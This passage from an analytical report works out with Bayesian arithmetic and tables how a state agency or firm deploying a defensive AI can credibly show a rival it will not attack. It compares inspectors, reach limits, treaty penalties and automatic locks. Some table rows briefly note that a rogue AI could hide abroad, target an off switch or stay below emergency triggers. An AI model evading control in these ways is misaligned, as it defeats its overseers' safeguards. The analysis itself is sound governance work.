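| Restricting reach | 90 per cent | 45 per cent | 540 | 144 | 21 per cent |
| Accepting inspectors | 90 per cent | 60 per cent | 486 | 86 | 15 per cent |

The same calculation in one line is

(0.4 × 0.8 × 0.45 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.8 × 0.45 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 1 × 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.15.

The rival holds back, though no single signal would have been enough. Restricting reach is the strongest signal, because benign deployers are twice as willing to do it as hostile ones. Funding is the weakest, because every benign deployer would provide it but so would most hostile ones. Patell and Guest also expect any one measure to be inadequate and suggest that several together might be enough.

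In their basic game, however, hostile deployers copy every signal that benign ones send. A rival that believed this would expect the same rates from both types, so its estimate would stay at 40 per cent. The rates in the table assume that real hostile deployers vary. Some would gain little from an attack, some are impatient, and some could not hide their plans from inspectors.

A missing signal is also evidence. Suppose the agency announces all three and then refuses the inspectors. Only 10 per cent of benign deployers would refuse, compared with 40 per cent of hostile ones, which leaves 54 benign deployers and 58 hostile ones. The rival's estimate rises to 52 per cent, higher than before the agency sent anything. The agency should make sure it can deliver every signal before it promises any.

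### When one deception covers all three

The figure of 15 per cent is based on the assumption that the signals are independent, so that a hostile deployer that has faked one is no more likely to fake the next. This is probably too optimistic, because a hostile agency patient enough to restrict its system's reach would probably also fund a hospital's defences to avoid giving itself away.

Suppose that every deployer willing to restrict its reach, benign or hostile, would also send the other two signals. Then 540 benign deployers and 180 hostile ones send all three, so the chance that the agency is hostile is 25 per cent, the same as if it had only restricted its reach. The rival therefore takes preventive action.

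The result is slightly worse if only the hostile deployers are so consistent. Some benign deployers would restrict their reach but refuse inspectors to protect their secrets, so only 486 would send all three signals, and the estimated chance that a deployer sending all three is hostile rises to 27 per cent. The rival can then hold back only if about 121 or fewer of the 400 hostile deployers would send all three. It should therefore ask how many hostile deployers would send the whole set, and not judge each signal separately.

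The agency should choose signals that are hard to fake for different reasons. Restricting the AI's reach takes away the means of attack, inspectors might discover a plan to attack, and a law passed in public means more officials would have to keep such a plan secret. Three donations would show only that the agency is willing to spend money.

CSET notes that several signals sent together can complement or contradict each other. If the agency admitted inspectors in the same month that its government secretly bought undisclosed software flaws, and the rival found out, the purchase could undo the effect of the inspections. But spending money on a promise can sometimes strengthen it. Patell and Guest suggest that voters may be angrier about a broken promise if the government also wasted money on it.

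Exceptions also affect the result. If a broad emergency clause raised the share of hostile deployers willing to restrict their reach from 45 to 70 per cent, even three independent signals would leave the estimate at 22 per cent. The agency would gain some freedom to act but lose the reassurance it wanted.

### Allowing for a change of mind

With the independent signals, the rival estimated a 15 per cent chance of attack. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that a benign agency will turn hostile before its system is ready, the rival adds 10 per cent of the remaining 85 per cent, or 8.5 points. This raises the chance of attack to about 24 per cent, so the rival no longer holds back.

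Further proof of the agency's present intentions would help only up to a point. To bring the total down to 20 per cent, the signals would have to cut the rival's estimate of the chance that the agency is hostile today to about 11 per cent. If the chance of a later change were above 20 per cent, even perfect proof of present intentions could not bring the total down to 20 per cent.

A binding device can help in both cases. If a device such as an automatic lock stops three attacks in ten, the chance of a successful attack falls from 24 to about 17 per cent, and the rival holds back again. The device doesn't have to be very reliable, because the signals have already lowered that chance. Without them, it would have to stop almost six attacks in ten.

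The next table shows what happens if the agency leaves out one signal, assuming that the rival never expected it.

| What the agency sends | Chance that it is hostile today | Chance of attack, allowing for a change of mind | Chance of attack with the binding device |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signals | 40 per cent | 46 per cent | 32 per cent |
| All three, independent | 15 per cent | 24 per cent | 17 per cent |
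| All except funding | 18 per cent | 26 per cent | 18 per cent |
| All except inspectors | 21 per cent | 29 per cent | Just over 20 per cent |
| All except restricted reach | 26 per cent | 34 per cent | 24 per cent |
| All three, but whoever restricts its reach sends them all | 25 per cent | 33 per cent | 23 per cent |

The agency could drop the funding and stay below the threshold, but the funding doesn't weaken its defence. It can't drop the limit on reach, even though that signal weakens its defence most. In the pessimistic last row, the agency needs a stronger device. One that stopped four attacks in ten would bring the estimate just below 20 per cent.

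The example is probably too harsh in one respect, because a limit on reach should also raise the rival's threshold.

### The same choice for a firm

A competitor loses so little by blocking the firm's software or complaining to a regulator that it will do either on slight suspicion. The firm should concentrate on preventing the more dangerous response, in which the competitor drops its own safeguards to catch up.

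The firm should start with a binding penalty because a court can enforce it, whereas the agency has to rely more on evidence. A competitor also learns less about a firm from the three signals than a rival state learns about the agency. Funding other people's defences is good marketing, so a hostile firm would do it nearly as readily as a benign one. Firms are already legally required to stay out of networks they don't have permission to enter, so almost every firm will promise to do so. An honest firm may refuse inspection by a competitor's engineers to protect its trade secrets, which makes a refusal much less suspicious than it would be from the agency. An auditor that both companies trust avoids this problem, and a firm that also refused the auditor would deserve more suspicion.

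The firm's contract can't bind its government. Pauly describes the same difficulty in cases where several states threaten one target. The target doubts one state's promise if another can punish it anyway, so a state that wants to be believed has to show that it controls the others.

A firm usually can't control its government, so it needs the government to accept the same limits. CSET also thinks AI commitments are more credible when public and private leaders give compatible messages. If the government says nothing, a foreign rival should judge the firm's system as if the government owned it.

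### The signals compared

The ratings below are judgements based on the arguments in earlier sections. They apply to a state deployer unless the row mentions a firm.

| Signal | What it reveals | What it binds | Whether a rival can check it | Cost to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledge or voluntary accord | Almost nothing | Little, since voters may excuse a breach | The words only | None, unless it rules out emergencies |
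| Funding others' defences | Little | Nothing, but the rival has less to lose | Yes, if the rival's engineers do the work | None, and it may help |
| Reporting and patching software flaws | Little | Closes some routes of attack | Published flaws only | Fewer ways into infected machines |
| Tool that recognises the defender AI | Little | Nothing, but it prevents mistakes | Yes, in joint tests | Some stealth |
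| Outside inspectors | Some | A good deal, if they would probably catch an attack early | Yes, if the rival helps choose them | Possible leaks |
| Reach limited by a neutral gateway | Some | Most attacks, while the limit lasts | Traffic, but not a hidden second system | High if a rogue AI can hide abroad |
| Entry only with the operator's consent | Some | Most attacks, if the system has no tools for breaking in | Partly | No help on machines outside the scheme |
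| Removing tools useful only for attack | Little | Reduces the gain from attacking | With difficulty | Low |
| Fewer copies | Little | Limits the damage | Chips, but not hidden copies | Slower response to large outbreaks |
| Delayed or restricted release | Little about attack | Nothing | The release, but not private use | Other defenders go without |
| Pause in training | Concern about losing control | Nothing | With difficulty | Later upgrades |
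| Model specification and internal rules | Little | Little, since the owner can change them | The published text only | Some delay |
| Approval by a legislature | Some | Some, if the legislature can defy the leader | The law, but not secret programmes | Delay, unless it approves some hunts in advance |
| Treaty or contract penalty | Little if accepted, more if refused | Strongly, if it exceeds the gain and someone can collect it | The terms, yes | Low, apart from false accusations |
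| Chips or money held abroad | Little if accepted, more if refused | Strongly, on the same conditions | Yes, through the host | Exposed chips |
| Automatic lock | Little | Can stop an attack in progress | The lock, but not spare copies | A forged alarm could disable the defence |
| Essential services in the rival's data centres | Little | Makes an attack hurt the deployer | Yes | The rival gains a hold over them |
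| Shared records and joint tests | Little at first | Nothing | Yes, against its own recordings | Reveals some methods |
| Standing observers with an off switch | Some | Most attacks through that gateway | Yes | A rogue AI could target the switch |
| Hotline and prior notice | Some, if the details prove true | Nothing | Yes | An hour or more |
| Published triggers for emergency entry | Little | Some, with independent verification | Yes, if it trusts a verifier | A rogue AI can stay just below them |
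| Long notice before withdrawal | Little | For the length of the notice | Yes | Slow response to a rival that cheats |
| Appointing officials with a record of restraint | Little | Nothing | Partly | None |
| Firm's monthly statement that no government has ordered an attack | A warning if it stops | Nothing | Only whether it appears | None |
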